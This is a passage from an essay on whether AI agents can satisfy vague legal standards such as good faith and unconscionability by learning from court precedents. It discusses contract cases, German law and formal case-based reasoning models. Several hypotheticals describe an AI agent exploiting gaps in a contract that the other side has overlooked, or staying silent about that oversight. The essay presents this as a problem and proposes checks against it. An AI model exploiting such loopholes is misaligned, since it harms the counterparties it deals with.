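### Two accounts of good faith

American law reads a duty of good faith into almost every contract, but lawyers disagree about what the duty means. In *Good Faith Revisited*, Summers (2009) returned to a view he first published in 1968, that good faith is an "excluder". On this view, the phrase has "no general meaning", in Summers's words (quoted by Feinman), and judges use it to rule out various kinds of bad faith. A lawyer therefore learns what good faith requires from what judges have condemned, such as evading the spirit of a deal or refusing to cooperate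 when the other side can't perform alone. Cromwell (2014) wrote in *Bhasin v. Hrynew*, a Supreme Court of Canada judgment, that an influential American summary of contract law largely adopted this account and that courts in most states have followed it.

Steven Burton, a law professor at the University of Iowa, wanted a test that judges could apply to new cases. He argued in 1980 that people give up certain opportunities when they sign a contract, and that they act in bad faith if they use their discretion under the contract to take those opportunities back. Burton continued his debate with Summers in a direct reply, *More on Good Faith Performance of a Contract* (1984).

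The house buyer who never applied for her bank loan acted in bad faith on both accounts. Burton would say that she gave up the chance to buy a different house when she signed, and used the loan condition to get it back. Summers would point to similar conduct that judges have already condemned. Cromwell describes a 1958 Canadian case in which a man regretted selling his land and tried to cancel on the ground that his wife wouldn't release her legal interest in it. He had not tried to get the release, and the court held him to the sale.

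To apply Burton's test, an AI agent has to work out what each side gave up, which is mostly a question about the deal. Summers's test requires it to know what people regard as bad faith, and precedents cover only the kinds that judges have already seen. Burton's account is therefore more favorable to the narrower-problem claim.

### The forgotten paragraph

In 1968 the retailer J.C. Penney sold some properties to General Electric's pension trust and leased them back for 25 years. Paragraph 34 of the lease let the tenant ask the trust to finance improvements costing at least $250,000. If negotiations failed, the tenant could buy the property for roughly its original price plus 6% for each year since the sale. By 1988 a partnership called Market Street Associates had taken over the lease of a shopping centre in Milwaukee. The price under paragraph 34 was apparently about $1 million, while the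 trust was asking $3 million.

William Orenstein, who ran the partnership, wrote to the trust asking for $2 million to finance improvements and didn't mention the lease. A second letter asked for financing "pursuant to the lease" but still didn't cite paragraph 34. The trust turned down the original request because it wasn't interested in loans under $7 million. Orenstein replied that he would look elsewhere, waited about five weeks, and then announced that the partnership was buying the property under paragraph 34.

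The trial judge ruled for the trust without holding a trial, but Posner (1991) sent the case back in *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey*. Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, accepted that people may profit from knowing the market better than the other side. A buyer needn't tell a seller that the goods are worth more than the asking price. But once they have signed a contract, neither side may deliberately take advantage of the other's oversight about its rights under it. Posner compared doing so to theft, which produces nothing of value and makes people spend money on locks. If tenants could do this, landlords would have to search every old lease before answering a letter.

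Posner, who cited both Summers and Burton, denied that good faith brings moral principles into contract law, and thought it would be "quixotic as well as presumptuous" for judges to try to improve business ethics. In his view, judges applying the duty of good faith try to work out what the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the problem. An AI agent could attempt this without a theory of fairness, but it would need to know what business people expect of one another.

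Burton's test is awkward to apply here because the partnership hadn't obviously given up anything. Paragraph 34 gave it the right to buy, and nobody would conclude from the lease that it had given up the chance to profit from its landlord's forgetfulness unless they already thought the trick unfair. Summers's account fits more easily, since "sharp dealing" can be added to its list of forms of bad faith, but the account gives an agent little help until a judge has made that addition.

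Posner thought the case depended on what Orenstein believed. If Orenstein thought the trust's officer, David Erb, knew about paragraph 34 or would surely look it up, his silence wasn't dishonest. If Orenstein was hoping that Erb wouldn't notice, he was trying to trick him. Orenstein had testified that it occurred to him that Erb might not know, though he considered this unlikely. The trial court ruled for the trust again, and the partnership appealed a second time to the Seventh Circuit, Posner's court.

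So the same letters could be lawful from one tenant and a breach of contract from another. An AI agent managing the lease would have found paragraph 34 in seconds, and from Erb's habit of not returning calls it might have estimated a 90% chance that he had forgotten it. If the agent had then kept quiet because of that estimate, it would have done what the trust accused Orenstein of doing. It would also have known, from the same insight into Erb, that one sentence about paragraph 34 was enough to comply. In disputes over contracts made by trading programs, courts have faced the related problem of whose knowledge counts.

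### A lie that fitted no category

Harish Bhasin spent about ten years building a sales force for Can-Am, a Canadian company that marketed education savings plans. His latest contract ran for three years and renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice. Larry Hrynew, a rival dealer, wanted to take over Bhasin's business and pressed Can-Am to force a merger. Can-Am drew up a plan that put Bhasin under Hrynew and told the securities regulator about it, but did not tell Bhasin.

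Can-Am also appointed Hrynew to audit its dealers, which would have let him see Bhasin's confidential records. When Bhasin objected, the company falsely told him that Hrynew had to keep the information confidential and that the regulator had rejected the idea of an outside auditor. In May 2001 Can-Am gave notice that it wouldn't renew, and most of Bhasin's sales agents went to Hrynew.

Can-Am had followed the wording of the contract, and Alberta's Court of Appeal dismissed Bhasin's claim. Cromwell, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, agreed that Can-Am's conduct fitted none of the situations in which Canadian courts had required good faith. Bhasin was neither an employee nor a franchisee, and treating the decision not to renew as a contractual discretion would have extended the earlier cases considerably. Cromwell therefore created a new duty, under which parties to any contract must not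 lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing it. The court awarded Bhasin $87,000, the value of his business.

This case is hard for Burton to explain because Can-Am had never given up the opportunity to let the contract expire. Cromwell noted that a broader duty of good faith wouldn't have helped Bhasin, because the company could have declined to renew. Can-Am's conduct was wrongful because it lied. Summers can accommodate the decision because his list can always grow, but nobody in 2001 could have learned from the list that it was about to grow.

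Cromwell also recognized a general principle that parties must perform their contracts "honestly and reasonably and not capriciously or arbitrarily". He expected judges to apply it mainly through existing doctrines, and warned them against "ad hoc judicial moralism". He wrote that people in business may sometimes cause others loss, even intentionally, while legitimately pursuing their own interests.

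An agent working for Can-Am in 2001 and relying on precedent might well have predicted that misleading Bhasin wouldn't breach the contract. If it had refused to lie anyway, it would have complied with a duty that no court had yet announced. A safety margin works better here than it did for the software update because, duties of confidentiality aside, telling the truth is rarely illegal.

The margin has to cover more than outright lies. Cromwell said that a party needn't disclose even a firm intention to end a contract. But in *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada found a breach where a customer had misled a contractor into believing that his winter maintenance contract would continue, even though the customer had given the ten days' notice the contract required. An agent that keeps its plans private therefore has to notice what the other side believes and correct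 any false belief it has encouraged.

### Section 242 of the German Civil Code

Good faith has a much longer record in Germany than in Canada. Under section 242 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, debtors must perform as good faith requires, taking customary practice into account. The section contains almost nothing else, so judges had to work out the details.

German lawyers have sorted the resulting decisions into groups. For example, people may not contradict their own earlier conduct after someone else has relied on it. They can lose a right by leaving it unused for so long that the other side reasonably concludes they will never use it. They also may not demand something they would immediately have to give back. In 2002 the legislature codified some of this case law in separate sections, including the power to adjust a contract when the circumstances it was based on have fundamentally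 changed. An agent handling a German contract dispute could usually start by finding the right group. The groups are roughly Summers's list, organized by judges and professors over a century, and they are good evidence that precedent can give a moral-sounding phrase a lot of definite content.

The groups helped less in 1923. Before the First World War, people had borrowed money in marks backed by gold. By November 1923 one US dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Currency statutes made paper marks legal tender at face value, so a borrower could pay off a mortgage for less than the price of a loaf of bread. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, had begun adjusting some contracts for rising costs, but for ordinary debts it had kept to the principle that a mark equals a mark.

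On 28 November 1923, in a mortgage case, Germany's Reichsgericht abandoned the principle that a mark was always worth a mark, whatever inflation had done to it. The court held that good faith could entitle the lender to more than the face value of the loan, and that good faith overrode the currency statutes because lawmakers hadn't foreseen such a collapse in the mark. A forecast based on earlier rulings about debts would have been wrong, but a person with an ordinary sense of fairness would have done better, since it was fairly obvious that borrowers shouldn't get their houses for nothing.

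Fairness alone didn't determine how much the borrowers owed. The lenders had lost nearly everything, but many borrowers had been ruined too. The court left the amount to the circumstances of each case, and in early 1924 a government decree set a general figure of 15% of the original gold value. A statute raised this to 25% for mortgages in 1925. An agent couldn't have predicted those percentages from moral understanding, however good, but after 1925 it could look them up.

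Ten years later German courts used the same kind of clause to bring Nazi principles into private law. In *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation", 1968), the law professor Bernd Rüthers described how judges and scholars remade private law after 1933 while leaving most of the code's wording alone. General clauses such as good faith and "good morals" were among their main tools. In 1933 the legal theorist Carl Schmitt told judges to interpret these clauses according to Nazi principles, and in 1936 the Reichsgericht declared that the Nazi worldview determined what "good morals" meant. Courts took protection away from Jewish employees and tenants before any statute required it. In 1938, for example, a Berlin court held that Jewish tenants couldn't rely on the tenancy laws because they couldn't belong to the community of a building's residents.

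An agent that accurately predicted how German courts would rule in 1938 would have helped landlords evict those tenants. It would have done something terrible while applying the standards as the courts did. Dworkin might object that the judges got the law wrong, because no morally defensible reading of the code allowed such rulings. But an agent could make that objection only by using the moral judgment that predicting courts was supposed to make unnecessary.

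Many of these judges had applied the same clauses competently for years before 1933. A person can therefore be skilled at applying a legal standard and still have very bad values, and an agent that follows the courts will be about as good as the courts are. This gives developers a reason to want value-alignment as well as law-following, but it doesn't show that the two are the same task.

It also complicates learning from precedent. An agent that learned good faith by giving equal weight to every German decision since 1900 would absorb some of the worst. It would need to know which decisions to disregard, and in this case, at least, it could learn that from later law. In 1958 West Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that judges must read the general clauses in the light of the basic rights in the new constitution.

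### The furniture store's contract

Unlike good faith, unconscionability usually concerns the contract itself rather than what people do under it. In the best-known American case, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a furniture store in Washington between 1957 and 1962. An obscure clause in the store's printed form spread each payment across everything the customer still owed money on.

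Suppose a customer owes $10 on a bed and $490 on a stereo. If she pays $50, the clause puts $1 toward the bed and $49 toward the stereo. She can't finish paying for the bed until she has paid for everything, and if she misses a payment, the store can take both. Farr (2023) recounts in *The Other Walker Thomas* that Williams paid on time for nearly five years before she fell behind, and that a US marshal then seized everything she had bought from the store.

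Her last purchase was a stereo priced at $514.95. She was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. The store knew the amount because the back of the contract listed it beside her social worker's name. The local appeal court condemned the store's conduct but found no law against it. The court noted that a Maryland statute on instalment sales would have let it help her, and suggested that Congress pass a similar one.

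In the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts could refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts, a point his court had never decided. He wrote that unconscionability generally involves a lack of meaningful choice for one side and terms that unreasonably favour the other. The terms have to be extreme by "the mores and business practices of the time and place", a test he said nobody could apply mechanically. Wright sent the case back without deciding whether this contract was unconscionable, because the trial court had made no findings on that question.

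Judge John Danaher dissented, pointing out that one person's luxury may be another's necessity, and that a washing machine could bring in an income for a family on public relief. He added that some stores take a big risk by giving poor customers credit and set their prices accordingly. He worried about how the ruling would affect the thousands of other instalment contracts that people in Washington signed every year.

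Wright and Danaher had the same facts and knew the same business customs, but they disagreed about how far a court should protect a poor customer from a bad bargain if protecting her might make it harder for others like her to get credit. An AI agent drafting the store's next contract couldn't settle that disagreement by studying the furniture trade.

### Is the concept empty?

Law professor Arthur Leff named the two halves of the unconscionability doctrine in a 1967 article. Procedural unconscionability is unfairness in how people reach the bargain, such as hiding an important term in small print. Substantive unconscionability is unfairness in the terms themselves. Many American courts require some of each, but accept less of one when there is more of the other.

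Leff meant this as criticism. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states were then adopting, allowed judges to refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts but didn't define the word, which Leff thought left the concept empty. Wright's test partly supports him, since under the full version a court decides whether the terms are "so extreme as to appear unconscionable", which is circular. Leff also complained that the opinion left unclear what the store had done wrong. If the problem was the clause, the store could remove it and keep selling stereos to people on public relief. But removing the clause wouldn't help if the problem was selling an expensive stereo to Williams.

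Even if Leff was right about the word, judges may still use it in a way that an agent can learn. In a 2004 survey of American decisions from 2002 and 2003, Susan Randall found that unconscionability challenges succeeded about half the time against arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and about a quarter of the time against other terms. Knowing the type of term therefore helps predict the outcome. But the survey covers only disputes that reached a published decision, so it doesn't show how often a court would strike out a term picked at random. A good lawyer might also be able to predict most of the individual outcomes, even where only half of the challenges succeed.

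Cromwell reports only "mixed success" among Americans who claimed that the other side had refused in bad faith to renew a contract. Some courts treated such a refusal like ending a contract early, while others held that a party is free to let a contract run out.

Legislatures can also make a vague standard more specific. The German Civil Code now lists many standard terms that businesses may not impose on consumers, and adds a general clause to cover other unfair terms, including ones businesses haven't thought of yet. An agent can check a draft against the list fairly easily, and software can already flag many kinds of unfair term.

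### A $14,500 fee

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. He had to accept a standard contract that sent every dispute to mediation and then arbitration, with Amsterdam as the official place of arbitration. Starting the process cost US$14,500, close to his annual income, and the contract didn't mention the fee. In 2017 Heller brought a class action claiming that Uber had broken Ontario's employment laws, and Uber asked the court to halt it.

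In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, Abella, Rowe and colleagues (2020) held for the majority of Canada's Supreme Court that the arbitration clause in Uber's contract with its drivers was unconscionable. Under their test, a finding of unconscionability requires unequal bargaining power and a resulting bargain that unduly favours the stronger side or harms the weaker. Uber had argued for a stricter test, under which the unfairness must be gross, the imbalance overwhelming and the exploitation deliberate. The majority rejected that test, writing that fairness is "not easily framed by formulae".

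They also held that a contract can be unconscionable even if the stronger side did not mean to exploit the weaker one, because accidental exploitation does just as much harm. Orenstein's state of mind could decide whether he had acted in good faith, but a lack of bad intentions would not have been a defence for an agent that drafted Uber's clause. The agent would have needed to notice the clause's effect on drivers.

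Justice Russell Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but not that it was unconscionable. He relied on an older principle that contracts may not deny people every means of enforcing their rights. In his view, the majority's approach gave judges almost no guidance and would leave results to intuition.

Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, thought the majority's threshold for unequal bargaining power was so low that it meant little for standard contracts. She didn't consider Heller helpless, because he could have taken as long as he liked to read the agreement and had made more than 300 complaints through Uber's internal procedure. She also doubted that anyone drafting a contract could predict the cost of every possible arbitration. But she would have halted Heller's lawsuit only on condition that Uber advance the filing fees.

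Eight of the nine judges refused to enforce the clause, and the ninth wouldn't have let Uber insist on it as written, but they disagreed sharply about why. An agent could have predicted that Uber would have trouble with this clause much more easily than it could have predicted what the court would say about unconscionability, because no driver would pay a $14,500 fee to recover a few hundred dollars in unpaid wages. If the fee had been $500, the prediction would have depended much more on the judges' reasons.

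### Why these standards stay vague

Courts and legislatures have specific rules against certain harsh terms, but a company can write a clause that falls just outside them. If a legislature responded to Heller's case by capping the fee to start an arbitration at $1,000, a company could charge $999, or charge $100 and require three trips to Amsterdam. Abella and colleagues gave this kind of evasion as a reason for having a general doctrine of unconscionability, which lets judges deal with such clauses.

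Posner similarly explained good faith as a ban on taking advantage of the other side in ways that nobody could have had in mind when they wrote the contract. No drafter can list such tricks in advance. A vague standard does leave honest people less certain, as Côté and Danaher warned, but this uncertainty hurts them less than it hurts someone who wants to know exactly how much unfairness the law allows.

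People can also disagree about what counts as a loophole. Abella and colleagues thought an earlier decision about arbitration contained a "significant loophole", which companies could exploit by choosing foreign law in their contracts. Côté replied that this was just how the rule ordinarily worked. As in Fuller's examples, we can't tell who was right without knowing the rule's purpose.

An AI agent that searches for the cheapest way to satisfy a contract may consider thousands of readings and find gaps that no human drafter noticed. Using such a gap is lawful under precise rules until somebody closes it, but where there is a duty of good faith, using it because the other side has overlooked it may itself be a breach. If the agent has learned only which gaps judges have closed, its search will tend to lead it to the others, as in the example of the 1,000 plans.

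Developers could instead have the agent check whether its plan would still work if the other side fully understood it. Orenstein's plan would have failed if Erb had read paragraph 34, and Can-Am's depended on keeping Bhasin from learning of it. Few drivers would knowingly have agreed to pay $14,500 to complain about their wages. This check requires the agent to predict what informed people would do, which is easier than deciding what is fair. The check needs an exception for superior knowledge of the market, which Posner allows, but developers can take that exception from precedent.

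The check doesn't help when people understand a bargain but have no choice. Abella and colleagues mention a ship's captain stranded at sea who agrees to pay an extortionate price for rescue. He knows what he is signing and would sign it again. In such cases they look at whether the stronger side has gained too much, for example by comparing the price with the usual market price, but a rescue at sea may not have a market price. An agent negotiating for the rescuer could be cautious and ask for much less than the captain would pay. To know how much less, it would need a sense of what people think a rescuer may fairly charge someone who can't refuse.

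## How much a stock of precedents settles, by formal model and by count

Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have written programs that generate legal arguments from decided cases. Their models define exactly when a precedent settles a new dispute, so anyone who accepts the models' assumptions can calculate how many new disputes a set of precedents settles. Many of these models deal with trade secrets, an area of law with its own standard of reasonableness. A company that sues a rival for taking its secret generally has to show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret.

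### Cases as lists of factors

A factor is a typical pattern of facts that gives a court a reason to decide for one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes the best-known list, from a program called CATO, which has 13 factors for each side. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee to get a trade secret, and it helps the defendant if the plaintiff had already told outsiders. The absence of a factor usually helps nobody, so a defendant gains nothing by not having bribed anyone. Security is an exception, because good security helps the plaintiff and having none helps the defendant, while something in between helps neither.

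A decided case then becomes a list of the factors favoring each side and a record of which side won. The model omits every other detail, like the client's white hat in Holmes's example.

The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into two models of how precedents bind later courts. In the result model, a precedent forces the outcome of a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning it has all the winner's factors from the precedent and no opposing factors that the precedent lacked. The reason model also considers the court's explanation. If the court relied on only some of the winner's factors, those factors alone outweigh all the opposing factors in that precedent.

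*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) puts the result model and the reason model in the same notation. Suppose a court decided for one side on the basis of factors *X*, although the other side had factors *Y*. Any set of factors that includes all of *X* then outweighs *Y* or any part of it, and a later court may not make a decision that implies the opposite ranking. *X* is always the full list of factors favouring the winner in the result model, but it can be shorter in the reason model.

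### A worked example

Suppose a food company sues a rival for copying its secret recipe, and the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable measures to protect it. Five factors could matter:

- P1: everyone who saw the recipe had signed a confidentiality agreement.
- P2: the company kept the recipe in a safe.
- P3: the company trained its staff to protect secrets.
- D1: the company showed the recipe to a supplier.
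- D2: the company let visitors photograph its kitchen.

In the precedent, the company had P1 and P2 in its favour and D1 against it. The court decided for the company and gave P1 as its reason, saying that the signed agreements were enough. The two models have these consequences for later cases:

| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 and P3 against D1 | Company must win | Company must win |
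| P1 and P2 against D1 and D2 | Court is free | Court is free |
| P1 against D1 | Court is free | Company must win |
| P1, P2 and P3 against D1 and D2 | Court is free | Court is free |

Adding staff training (P3) only strengthens the company's case, so the court must reach the same outcome. The photographs (D2) leave the court free to decide either way, because the earlier court never decided whether signed agreements and a safe outweigh photographs and a talk with a supplier combined.

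The two models give different answers for the company that has signed agreements but no safe. A decision against the company would mean that D1 outweighs P1. Under the reason model, the precedent has already established that P1 outweighs D1. Under the result model, the precedent has established only that P1 and P2 together outweigh D1, so the earlier result may have depended on the safe.

In the last row, the court is free to decide either way, even if everybody thinks staff training matters far more than a few photographs. A new factor on one side cannot cancel a new factor on the other in either model, because no court has compared them. To predict the decision, an agent would have to compare them itself.

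Courts can also extend a precedent without meaning to. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) reports Horty and Bench-Capon's finding that merely following a precedent's rule can change the law. Suppose a later court considers a company with P1 in its favour and both D1 and D2 against it. The court is free to decide either way. It decides for the company and again gives the signed agreements as its reason. P1 now outweighs D1 and D2 together, so no later court can use the photographs to avoid the precedent.

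### From 67 million cases to 150

With 26 factors, each present or absent, there are 2²⁶ possible cases, or about 67 million. No legal system will ever decide that many, but one precedent can settle thousands of them. Suppose the recipe precedent's three factors, P1, P2 and D1, are among the 26. In the result model, the precedent determines the outcome of every case that has P1 and P2 and no defendant's factor except perhaps D1. The other 11 plaintiff's factors and D1 can each be present or absent, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 cases, or one in 16,384 of all possible cases. In the reason model, P2 can be absent too, so the number doubles to 8,192.

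At that rate, even a large library of precedents would leave most combinations open. Bench-Capon's solution is to split each trade secrets case into issues, such as whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret, and whether the defendant got it by improper means. In his analysis, no issue depends on more than five factors or sub-issues, so each has at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. He calculates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue, even in the result model. That number is realistic, since an earlier prediction program used more than 180 real cases.

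If the five factors in the recipe example make up one issue, the same precedent settles 4 of the 32 combinations of factors (an eighth) in the result model and 8 (a quarter) in the reason model. By comparison, it settles less than 0.01% of whole cases in the result model.

Splitting helps because it lets a court use part of a precedent. One of Bench-Capon's examples is a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The distiller Jack Daniel's argued that the recipe couldn't be a trade secret because others could easily duplicate it, but the court held that this alone didn't rule out protection. The case involved a breach of confidence, so if courts had to compare whole cases, a defendant who had bribed an employee could dismiss it as a different kind of dispute. But how the defendant got the recipe has no bearing on whether it was valuable, so a court can still use the decision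 to judge the recipe's value.

The method assumes that once a court has answered a question, it no longer matters how close the answer was. But a judge might hesitate to protect a secret that was barely valuable and barely kept. *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) responds to a similar criticism from Bench-Capon himself, that some models of this kind ignore how strongly a court has established each intermediate finding.

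Bench-Capon also describes his calculation as rather optimistic. The law keeps changing, and any collection of precedents is likely to include some that were biased or wrong. The combinations are also not equally common, so precedents that cover a quarter of them might cover nearly all of a company's ordinary business, or almost none of the situations that lead to lawsuits.

### How consistent are real data?

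A small library of precedents is useful only if the precedents agree. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested how well various data sets fit the result model. They treated each row of data as a decided case and counted it as consistent if no other row forced the opposite outcome.

A data set based on Dutch tort law was 98.6% consistent. It contained all 1,024 combinations of ten facts, and a formula for when someone must pay for damage determined each outcome. The inconsistencies probably arise because one fact in the formula helps the injured person's case under one condition and weakens it under another.

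Records of 5,873 people arrested in Florida, including whether each committed another crime within two years, were only 8.1% consistent. A few unusual people caused much of the inconsistency. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. Because the model treats youth and a criminal record as reasons to expect another crime, his case forced the outcome "won't reoffend" for about 4,000 people, including 1,765 who did reoffend. Consistency rose to 100% when van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and earlier offences, and replaced what people did with the output of a simple prediction rule.

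These results are less discouraging for law than 8.1% suggests, because judges, unlike offenders, try to be consistent with those who came before them. But the young man's case shows that high coverage isn't enough, because a single odd decision can settle thousands of cases wrongly.

Decisions can also look inconsistent when they aren't. The Florida data include risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024), van Woerkom and colleagues found that at most 14% of these scores were consistent, although COMPAS calculates them largely with formulas that should give consistent results. They concluded that the data probably lacked facts the program had used, such as drug problems. COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise people, based mainly on the risk scores. When the researchers compared these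 recommendations with the program's ten-point scores, they found the recommendations 100% consistent. Two court judgments could likewise seem to conflict only because the published reports leave out the fact that explains the difference.

### When precedents conflict

Horty's original models assume that existing precedents are consistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example of precedents that aren't. One plaintiff took security measures and wins, even though it told outsiders its secret and rivals could work the secret out from the product. A second plaintiff loses despite having a stronger case. It took the same measures and rivals could also work out its secret, but it told nobody and the defendant deceived it.

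Suppose a third plaintiff took security measures and was deceived, but it had told outsiders the secret, and rivals could work it out. Under the result model, this plaintiff must win because the first one won, and must also lose because the second one lost.

Di Florio and colleagues build into their model one principle lawyers use to resolve such conflicts: the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), they also exclude decisions since overruled by a court with the power to do so, and decisions made in ignorance of a binding precedent. An agent can apply all these principles without any view about which plaintiff deserved to win. In 2020, O'Keefe claimed as an advantage of law that the legal system ranks its own pronouncements. But the ranking works only within one legal system, and it can select a bad decision as easily as a good one.

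### Deciding what counts as a factor

All these calculations start from a list of factors. To make that list, a court or an agent has to decide whether the raw facts amount to a factor, and that decision often takes much of the judgment that precedents were supposed to replace.

Suppose a company keeps its recipe in a locked drawer, but a dozen employees have keys. Bench-Capon points out that the legal text behind CATO's list of factors refers to the "extent" of the security measures, the "amount" of effort spent developing the information and the "ease or difficulty" of copying it. A court must therefore decide whether the locked drawer was secure enough to count as a security measure. The court still has to judge reasonableness, but it makes part of that judgment when deciding which factors apply, before it reaches a verdict.

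Precedents can also help by narrowing the range of cases an agent has to judge for itself. If a court has held that a locked drawer with two keys was enough, a safe is also enough. If another court has held that an open shelf wasn't enough, an open shelf beside the visitors' entrance isn't either.

This becomes harder when two quantities trade off against each other. Bench-Capon discusses Horty's example of whether someone who works abroad has changed their home for tax purposes. A court might say yes to someone who spent 36 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there, but no to someone who spent 48 months abroad and earned 20% there. Bench-Capon suggests combining the two quantities into one factor, "enough income given the length of absence", and drawing a line between the decided cases. But he notes that many lines would fit, so people can still argue about the cases in between.

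The hospital's agent has the same problem. Suppose courts have held that two hours of testing was enough when attackers had already reached the hospital next door, and that six hours was too little in a quiet week. Those decisions don't settle whether four hours is enough when the attackers are two states away.

The models also assume that each factor always favours the same side. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote a counterexample from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. They found the same difficulty in data on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Living far away helped the claim if the patient was an outpatient and hurt it if the patient was staying in the hospital. In a version of the data that consisted mostly of facts like this, at most about 67% of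 cases were consistent. When they removed those facts and adjusted the benefit formula to match, all the cases were consistent.

Testing time is like the pensioners' distance from the hospital, because whether an extra hour shows care depends on whether an attack is under way. We would expect this from McDowell's argument. Developers could fix this with a combined factor such as "tested long enough given the threat", but deciding whether it is present is nearly the same as deciding whether the contractor was careful.

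An agent also has to notice when a case contains a relevant fact that isn't on any existing list of factors, like the boxcars that hid the main line from John Pokora. In Horty's models, a new factor in the defendant's favour means that no earlier decision for a plaintiff binds the court. The existing lists don't show whether a new fact matters or which side it helps. The reasons judges gave in earlier cases might, but using them takes the kind of interpretation that the models leave out.

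### Does case law settle down?

Courts regularly admit new factors, which could either complete the law or keep it permanently unsettled. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, modelled this process with disputes about dog bites. In their example, the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place is are each rated from 0 to 1, and the owner should have used a leash if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An owner should therefore leash even a gentle golden retriever on a playground, but may let a pit bull run free in an empty forest.

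The first judge hears only about the dog, so the judge holds owners liable if their dogs are more aggressive than some threshold. If all combinations are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5, and the rule is wrong in 25% of cases. A later judge can distinguish a new case by how crowded the place was. This judge keeps the original threshold but adds that owners of gentle dogs are liable in places more crowded than 0.75, and that owners of aggressive dogs are excused in places less crowded than 0.25. The rule is then wrong in only 12.5% of cases.

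The later judge can also abuse the power to distinguish a precedent. If the first judge made every dog owner liable, one who sympathizes with owners can limit liability to the most crowded place imaginable, which abolishes it in practice. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that legal change nevertheless improves the law on average, even when judges are very biased, because the biases tend to cancel out while the added information remains. But they considered the conditions for fully efficient law implausibly strict. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), they also found that legal rules become unstable when courts overrule precedents instead of distinguishing them.

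The dog-bite law in this model stops changing once judges have considered both facts, because no others matter. In real disputes, there is no fixed limit on the number of facts that can matter. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traced one real rule over 35 years to test the theory that judge-made law tends toward efficiency. Richard Posner, the judge in the Milwaukee lease case, had long argued for that theory.

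They chose the economic loss rule, which limits when people can sue for negligence over purely financial harm. If a builder installs windows badly, the owner can't bring a negligence claim for the cost of reinstalling them, though the owner may be able to sue under the contract. If rain comes in and ruins the furniture, the owner can bring a negligence claim. Niblett and colleagues collected 461 construction disputes that American state appeal courts decided between 1970 and 2005:

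- In 290 disputes (63%), the court applied the rule.
- In 114 (25%), it made an exception that most states recognize, such as one for fraud.
- In 57 (12%), it made an exception that other courts reject. For each of these, Niblett and colleagues identified a factually similar case in which a court had applied the rule instead.

The rule and its recognized exceptions account for 88% of the decisions. That is encouraging for an agent that relies on precedent, especially since obvious cases rarely reach an appeal court. An agent that knew its own state's law could do better, because much of the disagreement was between states. For example, Colorado's courts consistently let homeowners sue builders for negligence, while courts in neighbouring Utah did not. In the five states with the most disputes, courts made the unusual exceptions only 6.6% of the time.

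Courts made fewer of the unusual exceptions until the mid-1990s, then began making more, so the law did not converge. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that it had. New facts don't seem to explain the reversal, since construction technology changed little and courts were mostly adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. Sympathy may explain some of it. Courts were more likely to make an unusual exception when the plaintiff had no written contract. They were also more likely to make one when a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant than when both sides were strong.

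The economic loss rule is also much more definite than a standard. Appeal courts still disagreed about it for 35 years, in an industry that hardly changed, so they will probably disagree at least as much about reasonable care in the use of new software.

Experience did help. States with more of these disputes made proportionally fewer unusual exceptions, and courts made fewer after a state's first ten decisions. This fits the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow's 1992 argument that turning a standard into a detailed rule is worth the cost when the same question comes up often. Working out a rule in advance costs money, but people can then apply it cheaply. Under a standard, people have to pay for advice each time they act, and courts have to work out the answer afterwards.

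AI agents could make some legal questions come up very often. Suppose a rule setting proper testing times for hospital software updates would cost $1 million to work out, and each decision under the present standard costs $50 in legal forecasting and delay. The rule would recover its cost after 20,000 decisions, which 20 agents each handling 1,000 updates a year would reach in one year. Courts are poorly placed to supply such a rule because nearly all of those updates would install without trouble and never lead to a lawsuit. A legislature or regulator could write it without waiting for a crash.

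## Judgments of reasonableness by people and by language models

When no precedent or regulation settles whether a contractor tested an update for long enough, an American jury usually decides. An agent trying to meet the reasonableness standard therefore needs to know what ordinary people consider reasonable. Psychologists and lawyers have studied this in experiments, and researchers have since asked language models some of the same questions. If the models answer as people do, they may already have much of the descriptive knowledge of values that legal standards require.

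### Between the average and the ideal

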